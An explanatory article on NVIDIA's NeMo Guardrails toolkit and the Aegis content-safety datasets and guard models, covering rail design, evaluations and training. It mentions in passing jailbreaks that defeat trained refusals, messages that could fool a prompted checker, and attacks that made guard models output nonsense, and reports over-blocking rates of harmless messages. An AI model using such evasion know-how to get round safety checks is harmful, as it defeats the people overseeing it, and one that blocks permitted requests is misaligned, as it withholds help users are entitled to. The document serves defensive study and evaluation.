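# NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails and the Aegis content-safety models

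## 2023: NeMo Guardrails and programmable rails

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit from the American chip company NVIDIA. Developers use it to place checks and rules between a chatbot's users and the language model that writes the replies. NVIDIA released the toolkit in April 2023, and in 2024 it began Aegis, a series of datasets and models for recognising harmful prompts and responses. The toolkit now offers models of this kind alongside its original, simpler checks.

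A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce plausible continuations of the text it receives. A language model application is ordinary software built around one. For example, a bank's help desk application takes a customer's message, adds the bank's instructions and perhaps some passages from its documents, sends all of this to the model, and shows the customer the reply. The bank seldom trains the model itself. It rents one from a company such as OpenAI, or downloads one, and inherits whatever behavior the model acquired in training.

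Many of those habits come from alignment training, a later stage in which the maker rewards the kind of response that human raters prefer. A model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon usually learned that refusal at this stage. NVIDIA calls such behaviour an embedded rail. It has the advantage of staying with the model wherever the model is used. However, Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) point out in *NeMo Guardrails*, the paper that describes the toolkit, that a developer cannot easily change an embedded rail afterwards, and that each new one requires a large set of responses rated by people. A bank that only wants its chatbot to avoid politics will not commission that work. Embedded rails can also be defeated by jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model break its safety rules, and by 2023 researchers had published several methods for writing them.

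The simpler alternative is to put the rule in the bot's instructions. *Topical Rails*, a tutorial in NVIDIA's documentation for the toolkit, shows how this can fail. Its demonstration bot answers employees' questions about company policy, and with instructions alone it declined a question about baking an apple pie. The user then claimed that company policy allowed staff to cook in the kitchen and included two apple pie recipes, and asked for the first. The bot agreed that the handbook contained two recipes and offered to list both.

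A runtime guardrail, or rail, is a check or rule that applies while the application is running and is separate from the model's training. The developer can read it, edit it and keep it when switching to another model. A rail can also block a harmless message, which is called a false positive, and a chatbot with too many false positives is useless even if it is safe.

### The release

NVIDIA released the toolkit publicly on 25 April 2023 (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots*, 2023). In *Right on Track*, the company's announcement, Cohen described three kinds of boundary. Topical guardrails keep an application on its subject, so that a customer service assistant does not answer questions about the weather. Safety guardrails are meant to keep answers accurate and appropriate, for instance by filtering unwanted language. Security guardrails limit the application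 to outside programs that the developer knows to be safe. Cohen added that nearly any software developer could write such rules in a few lines of code, without expertise in machine learning.

For the security aim, Rebedea and colleagues supply a sample application for calling an outside service, but they test only the topical and safety rails.

In its technical launch post, NVIDIA called the toolkit's approach "highly complementary" to alignment training, and nobody at the company presented it as a substitute. Rebedea and colleagues, who presented their paper at a computational linguistics conference in Singapore that December, went further and advised developers not to rely on the toolkit alone where they could avoid it, "especially for safety-specific rails". They said programmable rails (their term for the kind a developer writes) should work together with embedded rails, which are trained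 into the model. This advice matters for the test results below because the best of them come from a model whose embedded rails already provided most of the protection.

### Colang and the three steps

Designers were already writing rules for chatbots before 2023. In older tools such as Rasa or Google's DialogFlow, they write a fixed list of things a user might want and a fixed list of replies, and the software matches requests to replies. These bots stay on script, but they handle unlisted requests badly, and the lists take a lot of work to maintain. A language model without such rules can respond to requests nobody planned for, but it may stray from what the designer intended.

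Colang, the language NVIDIA devised for the toolkit, keeps the written rules but makes the lists less rigid. According to NVIDIA's *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax*, flow charts and similar devices are poorly suited to open-ended conversations with a language model, and a mix of English and Python seemed easier to learn than something entirely new. A Colang script has three kinds of block: one gives sample sentences for a type of user message, another gives wording for a type of reply, and a third, the flow, sets the order in which things happen. Each type of message has a canonical form, a short plain-language label for its meaning.

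The small script below is for a shop's chatbot and follows the pattern of the toolkit's starter example, which Mintlify's *Colang 1.0 Examples* reproduces.

```
define user ask about politics
  "Who deserves my vote this year?"
  "Is the new tax law any good?"

define bot decline politics
  "I can only help with orders and returns."

define flow politics
  user ask about politics
  bot decline politics
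```

Suppose a customer now types "Is the governor doing a good job?", which isn't in the script. The runtime, the part of the toolkit that stands between the customer and the main model, has to find a canonical form for it. When the application started, the runtime turned every sample sentence into a list of numbers, calculated so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It now does the same with the customer's message and finds the five sample sentences whose lists are most similar. It puts these sentences and their labels into a prompt, along with the general instructions, a sample conversation and the conversation so far. The main model then writes a label for the new message, ideally "ask about politics". The model can also write a label that isn't on the developer's list, which is the main difference from the older tools, whose lists were closed.

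The runtime then looks for a flow that starts with that label. In this example one exists, so the bot declines without the model choosing the next step. When no flow matches, the runtime prompts the model to generate a next step in the same notation, using the developer's flows as examples. Rebedea and colleagues describe a travel bot with a flow for booking bus tickets, which the model should be able to adapt for flights.

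Finally, the runtime sends the refusal exactly as the developer wrote it in the script. If the developer had not written one, the model would have generated a refusal, guided by the chosen step in its prompt.

In an August 2023 tutorial also titled *NeMo Guardrails*, Briggs gave a shopping assistant a flow much like this one and asked it what it thought of the president. The bot sent its scripted line about not liking to talk politics, then a newly generated offer to help with shopping. In the default set-up, the similarity search only chooses the examples, and a call to a language model decides the label. Briggs describes the search as if it settled the label by itself, without that slow call, which isn't quite right.

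That call is the weak point of a topical rail, since a flow can only act on a message that has received the right label. But it can also catch requests that another check misses. A separate check on incoming messages had let the apple pie request through. When NVIDIA added a cooking flow to the demonstration bot, with two sample questions about pasta, the model labelled the same request "ask about cooking" despite its talk about company policy, and the bot refused it. This is only one request, chosen by NVIDIA, which itself cautions that such rails depend strongly on the number and quality of the examples the developer supplies.

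NeMo Guardrails makes fewer model calls when the developer has scripted more of the exchange. In the traces that accompany NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*, a greeting with a flow and set replies took one call and 0.48 seconds. The question "What is the capital of France?" had neither a flow nor a set reply, and took three calls and 1.79 seconds.

### Four safety checks

A developer can implement rules that don't depend on the course of a conversation by writing a Python function and calling it from a flow. Rebedea and colleagues supplied four such checks, each of which simply sends a language model a prompt ending in a yes/no question.

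Before the main model answers, the jailbreak rail checks whether an instruction like the user's message would make a language model break its moderation policies or give answers it ideally should not. The output-moderation rail checks whether the finished reply is "legal, ethical and not harmful to any person". The published code for output moderation converts the result of this check to lower case and treats the reply as disallowed if the result contains the letters "no". The developer decides what the user then sees. In the sample flows, the bot withdraws its message and says that moderation rules forbid it.

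Both questions go to what the paper describes as a powerful, well-aligned model, so these programmable rails depend on the rails embedded in that model. The jailbreak rail also inserts the suspicious message directly into its own prompt, so the message's author might fool the checker as well as the main model.

The fact-checking rail is for applications that retrieve documents before answering. The model receives the retrieved passage and the draft reply, and must check whether the passage supports the reply, using no outside knowledge. If the passage doesn't support the reply, the application can respond with a message such as "I don't know."

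When there is no passage to check an answer against, the hallucination rail checks whether the model's answers are consistent. A model that is making something up tends to make up something different each time, so the runtime asks it the same question several times with the randomness turned up. It then joins *n* − 1 of the *n* answers together as context and asks the model, with the randomness at zero, whether the remaining answer agrees with them. This method is based on the earlier SelfCheckGPT. It misses errors that the model repeats every time. In the sample flow, the rail runs only on questions about people, a subject on which models at the time often made things up, and it leaves the answer in place with a warning attached.

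### The 2023 tests

All the models in these tests are old now, so the results are of little use for predicting what a developer would get today. The results are still the original evidence for the design.

To test the topical rails, Rebedea and colleagues used a dataset of customer messages to a bank, sorted into 77 intents. They made each intent a canonical form with a simple flow, and tested on 231 messages, three per intent. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 labeled 77% of the messages correctly with all the remaining examples stored, 65% with three per intent, and 50% with one. On a second dataset, of small talk, the corresponding figures were 89%, 82% and 65%. They conclude that a developer needs at least three examples for each canonical form. Three looks like a bare minimum, since accuracy on the banking data was still 12 points lower with three examples than with the full set.

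The newer gpt-3.5-turbo did far worse on the bank's messages, at 38%. It usually identified the right intent but worded the label differently, and the test required an exact match. When the researchers let the runtime accept the nearest label on the developer's list, the score rose to 73%. Small open models did well. Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model reached 76% with exact matching. Telling 77 kinds of banking query apart is probably harder than recognizing that someone has brought up politics. But the messages were ordinary questions from honest customers, so the test did not measure whether a model can catch someone trying to disguise the subject.

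The moderation test used 200 prompts. Half were attempts to provoke a model into bad behaviour, drawn from those that annotators had rated most successful in a collection by the AI company Anthropic. The other half were sincere requests for help. A prompt counted as blocked if the user got no real answer, whether a rail intervened or the model itself refused.

| Model and rails | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
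|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003, no rails | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003, jailbreak rail only | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003, both rails | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, no rails | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, both rails | about 99% | 2% |

The gain for text-davinci-003 is large. It is also surprising, because without rails the model answered three quarters of the harmful prompts, yet it could recognise most of them as harmful when asked. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the rails blocked about six more harmful prompts in every hundred but also produced two false positives.

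NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance*, the toolkit's evaluation page, reports lower results from a June 2023 moderation test, which used 100 random prompts from each collection and a simple version of the yes/no question. The rails blocked 80% of harmful prompts with text-davinci-003 and 70% with gpt-3.5-turbo. In the paper, gpt-3.5-turbo refused more than 70% without any rails, so the two tests can hardly be measuring the same thing. The random sample may have included many mild prompts that no check would have reason to block.

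The false positives are more worrying. In January 2024 NVIDIA tested a longer version of the jailbreak question on ToxicChat, a set of 10,165 user messages of which about 7% were harmful. The check caught 85% of the harmful messages, but only 16% of the messages it flagged were harmful. It blocked about 3,300 harmless messages, roughly a third of all the harmless ones, compared with 2% to 5% in the paper's 2023 test. That test hid the problem almost completely because half its prompts were flagrantly harmful and the other half plainly innocent. NVIDIA called the check's behaviour "overly defensive". Llama Guard, which Meta had trained specially for this job, caught only 44% of the harmful messages, but about 67% of the messages it flagged were harmful.

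To test fact-checking, the researchers took passages with questions and correct answers from MS MARCO, a public dataset, and had text-davinci-003 rewrite some of the answers so that they sounded similar but the passage no longer supported them. Half the answers were supported, so guessing would score 50%. Both OpenAI models scored about 80%. In a repeat in November 2023 with 200 answers, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 82.5%, accepting 76% of the supported answers and rejecting 89% of the unsupported ones. An application that relied on it would have withheld about a quarter of its good answers. AlignScore, a much smaller model trained for this kind of comparison, scored 88.5% in its larger version and took roughly a tenth of the time, not counting network delays.

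The hallucination test had only 20 questions, each based on a false premise, such as when an undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was founded. The right response was to decline or at least express doubt. Text-davinci-003 never did so without the rail, which caught 70% of its fabricated answers. Gpt-3.5-turbo responded correctly to 65% of the questions without the rail. With the rail, it reached 95% according to the body of the paper, but the appendix gives a gain of 25 points, which makes 90%. NVIDIA's evaluation page also gives 90%. The two figures differ by one question out of 20, so the percentages are only rough measures. Rebedea and colleagues do not report how often the rail casts doubt on correct answers to sensible questions.

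### Cost, and what the samples were for

Rebedea and colleagues estimate that the three-step method costs about three times as much as an ordinary reply and takes about three times as long. The calls run one after another because each needs the result of the one before. Fixed flows and set replies save some of this cost and time, and the toolkit later gained an option to get the label, next step and reply from a single call. On the banking messages, that option lowered text-davinci-003's labelling accuracy only from 77% to 75%, so much of the original cost and delay may have been avoidable. Safety checks add to both. With one check on the input and another on the output, the refused apple pie request took four model calls and about three seconds.

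The authors offered the sample applications as demonstrations of how to build a rail, "not as out-of-the-box safety features", and urged developers to strengthen the rails and test them thoroughly before releasing anything to the public. They hoped to supplement the prompted checks with more powerful customised models for some of these rails. NVIDIA has kept the warning in place since. In its *Guardrails Library*, it tells developers to treat the sample yes/no prompts as a starting point and to run their own evaluation before production use. In the project's GitHub description, as of 2026, it still leaves each developer to determine whether the built-in rails suit their application.

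## 2024: The first Aegis dataset, guard models and ensemble

The toolkit's prompted moderation rails rely on what a general-purpose model already classes as harmful. A guard model is instead trained on examples that people have labelled using a risk taxonomy, which is a written list of harm categories. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) introduced NVIDIA's first such taxonomy, along with a dataset, several guard models and a method for choosing between the models while an application runs.

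### What Llama Guard lacked

NVIDIA started from Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. Until then, developers who wanted a ready-made check usually used a moderation API, an online service that scores text for things like insults or threats. Companies had built these services to moderate comments and posts, and Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) argued in *Llama Guard* that they make poor guardrails for a chatbot. The services treat a user's question and a chatbot's answer alike, although asking for something and supplying it are different acts. Each service enforces one fixed policy, and developers cannot retrain it because they can only send it text. The services also run on models much smaller than a modern language model.

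Llama Guard is a language model that Meta made by further training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. Its instructions list six harm categories and describe what is allowed and forbidden in each. It replies "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it gives the codes of the categories involved. Because the rules are part of the input, a developer can change them without retraining the model.

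Ghosh and colleagues agreed that the APIs would handle new kinds of risk poorly, because each has a fixed set of outputs. Llama Guard adapts more easily, but Meta had not made all of its training data public, so outsiders could not fully check or extend it. Its categories were also too coarse for some customers. One covered both violence and hate, and another covered both adult sexual content and the sexual abuse of children. The operator of a service for crime writers might want to permit violence but block hate, which is difficult when the model reports both under the same code.

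### The taxonomy and Needs Caution

The new taxonomy has 13 main categories. Twelve name a harm: hate, violence, threats, harassment, profanity, sexual content, sexual content involving minors, suicide and self-harm, illegal weapons, controlled substances, criminal planning or confessions, and private information. The thirteenth is called Needs Caution in the instructions for the models built on Llama Guard. Each category lists what text should not do and what it can do. Under violence, for example, text can discuss violent events in history but should not contain vivid descriptions that make the reader uncomfortable.

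Annotators could also choose "Other" and write in a harm. Their answers yielded nine more categories: illegal activity, immoral conduct, unauthorized advice, political campaigning or misinformation, fraud, copyright violations, economic harm, high-risk government decisions and malware. The dataset has only 132 "Other" labels, an average of about 15 per category, and the models' instructions don't include these categories. They are therefore better understood as suggestions for a later taxonomy than as categories the 2024 models could assign.

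The Needs Caution label is for messages that can't be judged safe or unsafe without more context. The guidelines give the example "Off-course you want to hurt me!", which could be a joke, a line from a play or a plea for help. With only safe and unsafe labels, annotators would have to guess, and every developer would have to accept their guesses. With the extra label, a children's tutoring service can block ambiguous messages while a fiction-writing tool lets them through.

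Under the models' instructions, the Needs Caution label covers ambiguous text as well as text that is generally toxic or immoral or that goes against social norms. A developer who treats the label as safe therefore lets through both ambiguous messages and ones that annotators found distasteful. The label appears 3,461 times, on about 13% of the data.

### Twelve annotators

The prompts come from a public Anthropic collection of conversations about harmlessness, and a model from Mistral wrote new responses to them. Some items contain only a prompt, and others a whole conversation. NVIDIA had collected 26,541 items when the paper appeared, but it trained the guard models on an early batch of 11,000. The most serious categories are among the rarest. The full set has 2,979 labels for criminal planning or confessions, but only 190 for suicide and self-harm, 91 for threats and 66 for sexual content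 involving minors.

Twelve annotators labelled the dataset, eight with a background in creative writing and four in engineering. At least three of them labelled each item independently. Project leads rechecked at least 15% of the items and sent back corrections with explanations. Such audits make labels more consistent, partly by spreading the leads' own interpretation of the rules.

The annotators agreed about 74% of the time. Ghosh and colleagues do not say whether this means agreement on the exact category or only on safe versus not safe. Two people who assigned labels at random, in the proportions found in the dataset, would agree on the category about 20% of the time and on safe versus not safe about 53%. A standard correction for chance, which sets random agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1, turns 74% into roughly 0.68 for exact categories or 0.45 for safe versus not safe. *WildGuard*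 (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which describes a competing dataset and guard model, reports a chance-corrected figure of 0.55 for whether a prompt is harmful. The Aegis labels are probably about as consistent as others of the time. But trained people still disagreed often, so a model that reproduced the final labels perfectly would partly be reproducing this team's habits.

All twelve annotators lived in the United States. Ghosh and colleagues describe them as varied in age, race and religion, but people in one country still share laws and customs. This probably matters little for a request to build a bomb, but more for profanity, alcohol, firearms and hate speech. The written policy also has an American slant. Its list of characteristics protected from harassment includes being over 40 and being a military veteran, both familiar from US employment law. The rule on hate also mentions groups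 protected under German and British law, which the annotators had to apply without living in either country. Developers outside the United States would have good reason to relabel a sample before relying on the models.

A more technical weakness is that annotators gave each exchange a single set of labels. In the paper's sample, a user asks how to ship a bomb and the Mistral model offers ideas, so the same labels fit both the request and the reply. If the model had refused, annotators could not have marked the reply as safe separately from the harmful request. *Aegis2.0* (2025) added separate labels for responses.

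### Defensive and Permissive

NVIDIA trained two versions of Llama Guard on the 11,000 examples. Needs Caution counted as unsafe for the Defensive model and as safe for the Permissive model. NVIDIA also trained a defensive version of NeMo43B, one of its general-purpose models, which has 43 billion parameters.

They used low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. A typical weight matrix *W* in a model of Llama Guard's size has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or nearly 17 million numbers. The correction is the product of two thin matrices, *B* with 16 columns and *A* with 16 rows, and the adapted model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. Training changes only the roughly 131,000 numbers in *B* and *A*, less than 1% as many as in *W*. The rank of the correction, here 16, limits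 how complicated the change can be.

The two released models consist of these corrections, so they need Llama Guard to run. NVIDIA's *nemo_curator.stages.text.classifiers.aegis*, a reference page for its data-preparation software, still lists both for labelling text and tells users to get access to Llama Guard from Meta first.

### What the scores measure

Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, and recall is the share of harmful items that the model flags. The F1 score combines them:

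F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. In the January 2024 ToxicChat test, for example, Llama Guard's precision of 67% and recall of 44% give an F1 of 0.53, compared with 0.27 for the toolkit's prompted check.

F1 depends on the threshold the developer sets for blocking a message. Llama Guard gives a probability that the first word of its reply is "unsafe", and the application blocks the message if this probability reaches the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but usually blocks more harmless ones too. AUPRC doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at every possible threshold, and is at most 1. A high AUPRC means that the model tends to give harmful messages higher scores than harmless ones, even if its usual threshold is badly chosen.

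Ghosh and colleagues report AUPRC and F1 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, ToxicChat and 1,199 items of their own. Each cell below gives the two scores in that order, with a dash for a missing figure.

| Model | OpenAI's set | ToxicChat | NVIDIA's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.845 / 0.76 | 0.664 / 0.58 | 0.930 / 0.62 |
| Defensive | 0.844 / 0.68 | 0.699 / 0.64 | 0.941 / 0.85 |
| Permissive | 0.847 / 0.77 | 0.703 / 0.68 | 0.941 / 0.76 |
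| OpenAI's moderation API | 0.856 / – | 0.588 / – | 0.895 / 0.34 |
| NeMo43B | – / 0.59 | – / 0.47 | – / 0.83 |
| NeMo43B, defensive | – / 0.71 | – / 0.66 | – / 0.89 |

On NVIDIA's own set, F1 rose from 0.62 for Llama Guard to 0.85 for Defensive, but AUPRC rose only from 0.930 to 0.941. Llama Guard already ranked the messages almost as well, so much of the F1 gain looks like the result of a better-placed threshold. A developer might have got that part of the gain by lowering Llama Guard's threshold for "unsafe". OpenAI's API shows a larger gap between the two measures, with an AUPRC of 0.895 and an F1 of only 0.34.

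The 0.85 is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the test set is harmful: 639 items are unsafe, 148 ambiguous and 412 safe. A checker that flagged every item would score 0.79 if the ambiguous ones counted as unsafe, or 0.70 if they counted as safe. Llama Guard was also at a disadvantage because the researchers ran it with Meta's six categories, so its instructions left out NVIDIA's rule against profanity, for instance. The paper does not test Llama Guard with NVIDIA's rules in its instructions, so it does not separate the effect of the training from the effect of the rules.

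An outside experiment supports the threshold explanation. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, gave guard models a message consisting of a single space. The probability of "safe" was 76% for Llama Guard, 53% for Permissive and 29% for Defensive, so Defensive rated "unsafe" as more likely even when the message had no content.

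That lean is a disadvantage on other people's data. On OpenAI's set, Defensive's F1 fell to 0.68 from Llama Guard's 0.76, while its AUPRC stayed practically the same. Rao and colleagues found a similar drop, from 0.76 to 0.68, when they ran the models themselves. They also used each Aegis model as a filter around a chatbot and sent the chatbot disguised requests, some harmful and some innocent. Harmful requests succeeded 80% of the time with no filter, 33% with Permissive and 12% with Defensive. But users got a refusal for 16.0% of the innocent requests under Defensive, compared with 3.6% under Permissive.

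On ToxicChat, AUPRC rose from 0.664 to about 0.70 for both models, so the training did more than make them cautious. But they got worse at judging some responses. Rao and colleagues tested them on replies to prompts that are dangerous or only sound dangerous. F1 for spotting harmful replies was 0.82 for Llama Guard, 0.60 for Permissive and 0.53 for Defensive. The shared labels for prompt and response may be one cause, though a general tendency to answer "unsafe" would also lower F1.

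Ghosh and colleagues also ran smaller tests, including one on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 plainly harmful prompts. Llama Guard caught 87%, Permissive 98% and Defensive 100%. The set has no harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure false positives, and a model that flagged everything would also score 100%.

The jailbreak test used two kinds of attack on the guard models themselves, one of which never worked on any of them. The other succeeded against Llama Guard 67% of the time before fine-tuning and 33% after, and against NeMo43B 89% before and never after. Many of the successful attacks made the guard model produce nonsense or nothing, so an application needs a rule for guard replies it cannot read. The test used only 30 prompts for the attack that worked. The unrounded figure for NeMo43B, 88.88%, is not a possible share of 30, so some results are probably missing from the count.

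### Choosing between the models

Defensive did better on NVIDIA's data and Permissive on the other two sets, so a developer can't know in advance which will suit a new application. Ghosh and colleagues proposed running several guard models together and learning from feedback which one to trust. The method comes from a branch of mathematics called online learning, where the candidate models are called experts.

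Each of the *K* experts starts with a weight of 1. When a message arrives, the system picks one expert at random, with a probability proportional to its weight, and follows its verdict. Feedback then reveals the right answer, and each expert has a loss ℓ, which in the simplest case is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The system updates every weight *w*, including those of the experts it did not pick:

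new *w* = *w* × e^(−ηℓ)

The learning rate η controls how fast an expert loses influence. Regret is the system's expected total loss minus the total loss of the single expert that was best in hindsight.

It takes only a few steps to bound the regret. In one round, the sum of all the weights shrinks by a factor of Σ *p*e^(−ηℓ), where *p* is each expert's chance of selection. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma puts this factor at no more than e^(−ηm + η²/8), where *m* is the system's expected loss in that round. The weights add up to *K* at the start, so after *T* rounds with a total expected loss of *M*, their sum is at most *K*e^(−ηM + η²T/8). It is also at least the weight of the best expert alone, which is e^(−ηB) if that expert's total loss is *B*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

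*M* − *B* ≤ (ln *K*)/η + η*T*/8

The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln *K* / *T*), and the regret is then at most √(*T* ln *K* / 2). This is the O(√(*T* log *K*)) guarantee that Ghosh and colleagues cite. Because this bound grows more slowly than the number of messages, the average regret per message falls towards zero. With three experts, the paper's η of 0.05 and the 1,680 prompts in OpenAI's set, the right side allows about 32 more errors than the best expert makes.

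If three experts have made 10, 20 and 30 errors in 100 rounds and η is 0.05, their weights are e^(−0.5), e^(−1) and e^(−1.5), or about 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22. Dividing each weight by their sum gives selection probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The system therefore follows one of the two worse experts almost half the time. If the error rates continue, it will be wrong on about 17% of the next messages, compared with 10% for the best expert. After 1,000 rounds at those rates, it would pick the best expert more than 99% of the time.

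The guarantee is only that the system should do about as well as its best expert in the long run. The system follows one expert's verdict at a time and never combines them, so if every expert misses a certain kind of harm, the system will miss it too. This is a real risk because all three Aegis models were trained on the same 11,000 examples and two of them are versions of Llama Guard.

The basic method is also slow to switch when a different expert becomes the best, so the researchers tried a second update, which they describe as adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each weight. However, the formula they print adds a constant, e^(−e^(−1/η)), which is about 0.98 at their setting of η = 0.26. Adding the same amount to every weight in every round keeps the weaker experts available but also prevents the best one from dominating. With error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, the selection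 probabilities would stay around 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 however long the system ran, and the regret bound would no longer hold. Ghosh and colleagues report that this version also approached the best expert, so their code probably differed from the printed formula.

Both versions need a source of correct answers. In the experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4 supplied them and the system had no access to the human labels, so it was learning which guard model agreed most with GPT-4. When Inan and colleagues tested GPT-4 on Meta's test prompts, it caught 95% of the harmful ones, but 28% of the prompts it flagged were harmless. Feedback with that kind of error could lead the system to favour the stricter guard models.

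Ghosh and colleagues expected a company's compliance staff to take over this role in practice. The researchers suggested short learning phases followed by much longer periods in which only the winning model runs, because staff cannot check every message and running every guard model on every message is expensive. The regret bound covers only the rounds with feedback, so during the long periods the company would depend on its own monitoring to notice changes in the messages.

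## 2025 to 2026: Aegis 2.0 and the guard models used in the toolkit

By 2024 companies could train their own guard models on several public datasets, but most were difficult to use for commercial products. GPT-4 had generated 85% of the training examples in WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, and this limits its commercial use. ToxicChat's responses came from Vicuna, a chatbot trained on ChatGPT conversations that people had shared, and BeaverTails' responses also came from a model trained on OpenAI output. In *Aegis2.0*, a paper it presented at a computational linguistics conference in April 2025, NVIDIA gives these licensing problems as its main reason for building a second dataset.

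The second reason was that the labels in ToxicChat and WildGuardMix only mark text as harmful or harmless, with no categories of harm, while an application that blocks a message usually has to tell the user why. WildGuardMix also contained little about suicide or the sexual abuse of children.

### The dataset

Aegis 2.0 has 34,248 samples: 16,880 prompts alone and 17,368 prompts with a response. NVIDIA kept the Anthropic prompts from the first dataset and added three collections, including one of jailbreaks that people had posted online. An early Mistral model generated most of the responses. Because it had little safety training, it often complied with harmful requests, which helped NVIDIA collect bad answers but left the dataset with too few refusals. NVIDIA therefore used Google's Gemma 2 to generate 5,200 refusals. Some are blunt, while others offer a different kind of help or explain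 the likely consequences.

The taxonomy keeps the 12 core harms of 2024 and adds nine finer ones, based on what annotators had written under "Other". These are nearly the same as the previous nine, with manipulation in place of economic harm. This time they appear in the guard model's instructions, so the model can assign them. The standard instructions list 23 entries: the 21 harms, "Other", and "Needs Caution" for ambiguous content.

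### People first, then a jury

Annotators again judged each conversation as a whole. NVIDIA then labeled the prompt and response separately. If most annotators found the conversation safe, both parts count as safe. If most found it unsafe, the prompt counts as unsafe and three language models (two from Mistral, plus Gemma 2) vote on the response.

NVIDIA demonstrates one of its later models with an exchange in which a user asks how to shoplift without getting caught and the chatbot declines because shoplifting is illegal. Annotators would mark this conversation unsafe because of the request, so the prompt becomes an unsafe example. The reply becomes a safe example if at least two of the three models in the jury classify it as safe.

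The rule works less well in the opposite case, when the Mistral model gave an offensive answer to an innocent question. The question was also labelled unsafe, on the reasoning that it had drawn out a harmful reply. A guard model trained on such examples may learn to block innocent questions. For its 2026 *Nemotron 3 Content Safety Model*, NVIDIA generated extra examples of safe prompts with unsafe responses, because these were rare in its human-labelled data.

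The licence prevented NVIDIA from using WildGuard's labels directly, so it tested combinations of models and instructions on 2,000 samples and chose the jury whose verdicts best matched WildGuard's. This was a reasonable workaround, but the jury probably shares some of WildGuard's mistakes, and there were no human labels for responses alone that could have exposed them.

The figures for the human work, including the 74% agreement, are the same as in the first paper. People labelled 29,048 of the samples, compared with 26,541 collected by the time of the first paper. Much of the human labelling is therefore probably the same, and the agreement figure may not be a new measurement. The concern about American judgments also applies.

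### How the trained model did

NVIDIA fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the new data, treating Needs Caution as safe, and called the result AegisGuard. Llama Guard 3 starts from the same Meta model, so comparing the two mostly shows the effect of their training. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

| Model | OpenAI's set, prompts | WildGuard's set, prompts | WildGuard's set, responses | XSTest, responses | Average |
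|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.700 | 0.904 | 0.764 |
| WildGuard | 0.721 | 0.889 | 0.754 | 0.947 | 0.828 |
| AegisGuard | 0.770 | 0.821 | 0.757 | 0.883 | 0.808 |
| AegisGuard with topic-following data | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.775 | 0.862 | 0.816 |

The printed average for Llama Guard 3 is wrong. Its four scores average 0.790, so AegisGuard's lead is 0.018 rather than 0.044, and Llama Guard 3 is ahead on two of the four tests. WildGuard has the best average, but three of the four tests use the kind of data it was trained on. It came last on OpenAI's set, which was new to all of these models.

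AegisGuard did better on its own test set, scoring 0.868 on prompts against WildGuard's 0.819, and 0.866 on responses against WildGuard's 0.835. But the jury also labeled the responses in that set, so the response score partly measures how well the model learned to reproduce the jury's labels.

NVIDIA also removed parts of the training to see what each contributed. The jury labels mattered most by far. In a version without the synthetic refusals, replacing the jury's labels with the whole-conversation labels lowered the average from 0.803 to 0.653, and the scores on responses fell to little better than chance. WildGuard's labels would have raised the average to 0.824, so avoiding them for licensing reasons slightly reduced accuracy.

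With the nine finer categories included, adding refusals to the training data raised the average only from 0.803 to 0.808. This longer list scored higher than the core list when the training data had no refusals (0.803 to 0.787), but slightly lower when it did (0.808 to 0.813). The finer categories are still useful for telling users why a message was blocked, but these results don't show that they make the safe-or-unsafe decision more accurate.

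### Learning to read the rules

A developer who needs a rule that appears in no standard taxonomy, such as a ban on personal investment advice, can write it into the guard model's instructions, as with Llama Guard. But almost every safety example in training comes with the same list of harm categories, so a model can do well by memorising what NVIDIA considers harmful and making little use of the list in its instructions.

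Topic-following data makes that shortcut less useful. It consists of 1,080 conversations across nine domains, each with its own detailed instructions for the chatbot. For each message, the model has to decide whether the chatbot should engage or deflect. In one conversation, a bank's chatbot is answering questions about foreign exchange when the user asks what community outreach the bank does. The question is harmless and would be fine in a different conversation, so the model has to read the instructions to get the answer right. This is probably why the data also helps with new safety policies, since both tasks require comparing a message with rules supplied at that moment.

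NVIDIA tested this with four policies that it supplied only at run time. Adding topic-following data raised F1 from 0.722 to 0.748 for financial advice, from 0.875 to 0.890 for legal advice, from 0.895 to 0.941 for medical advice, and from 0.699 to 0.772 for requests for explicit images. The gains are consistent but mostly small, and the test prompts were synthetic. The three advice policies weren't entirely new, because the training taxonomy already had a category for unauthorized advice.

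### From Aegis to Nemotron

NVIDIA has renamed nearly everything in this series. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) gives the current names of Aegis 2.0, now Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2, and AegisGuard, now Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2. NVIDIA also distributed AegisGuard as NemoGuard 8B ContentSafety. It trained that release on about 8,000 topic-following samples as well as the safety data, and the model returns verdicts on the prompt and the response in a single call.

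| First release | Model | Main addition |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | NemoGuard 8B ContentSafety (Safety Guard V2) | Separate verdicts for prompt and response |
| August 2025 | Safety Guard 8B v3 | Nine languages |
| November 2025 | Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Written policies, optional reasoning |
| March 2026 | Nemotron 3 Content Safety | Images |
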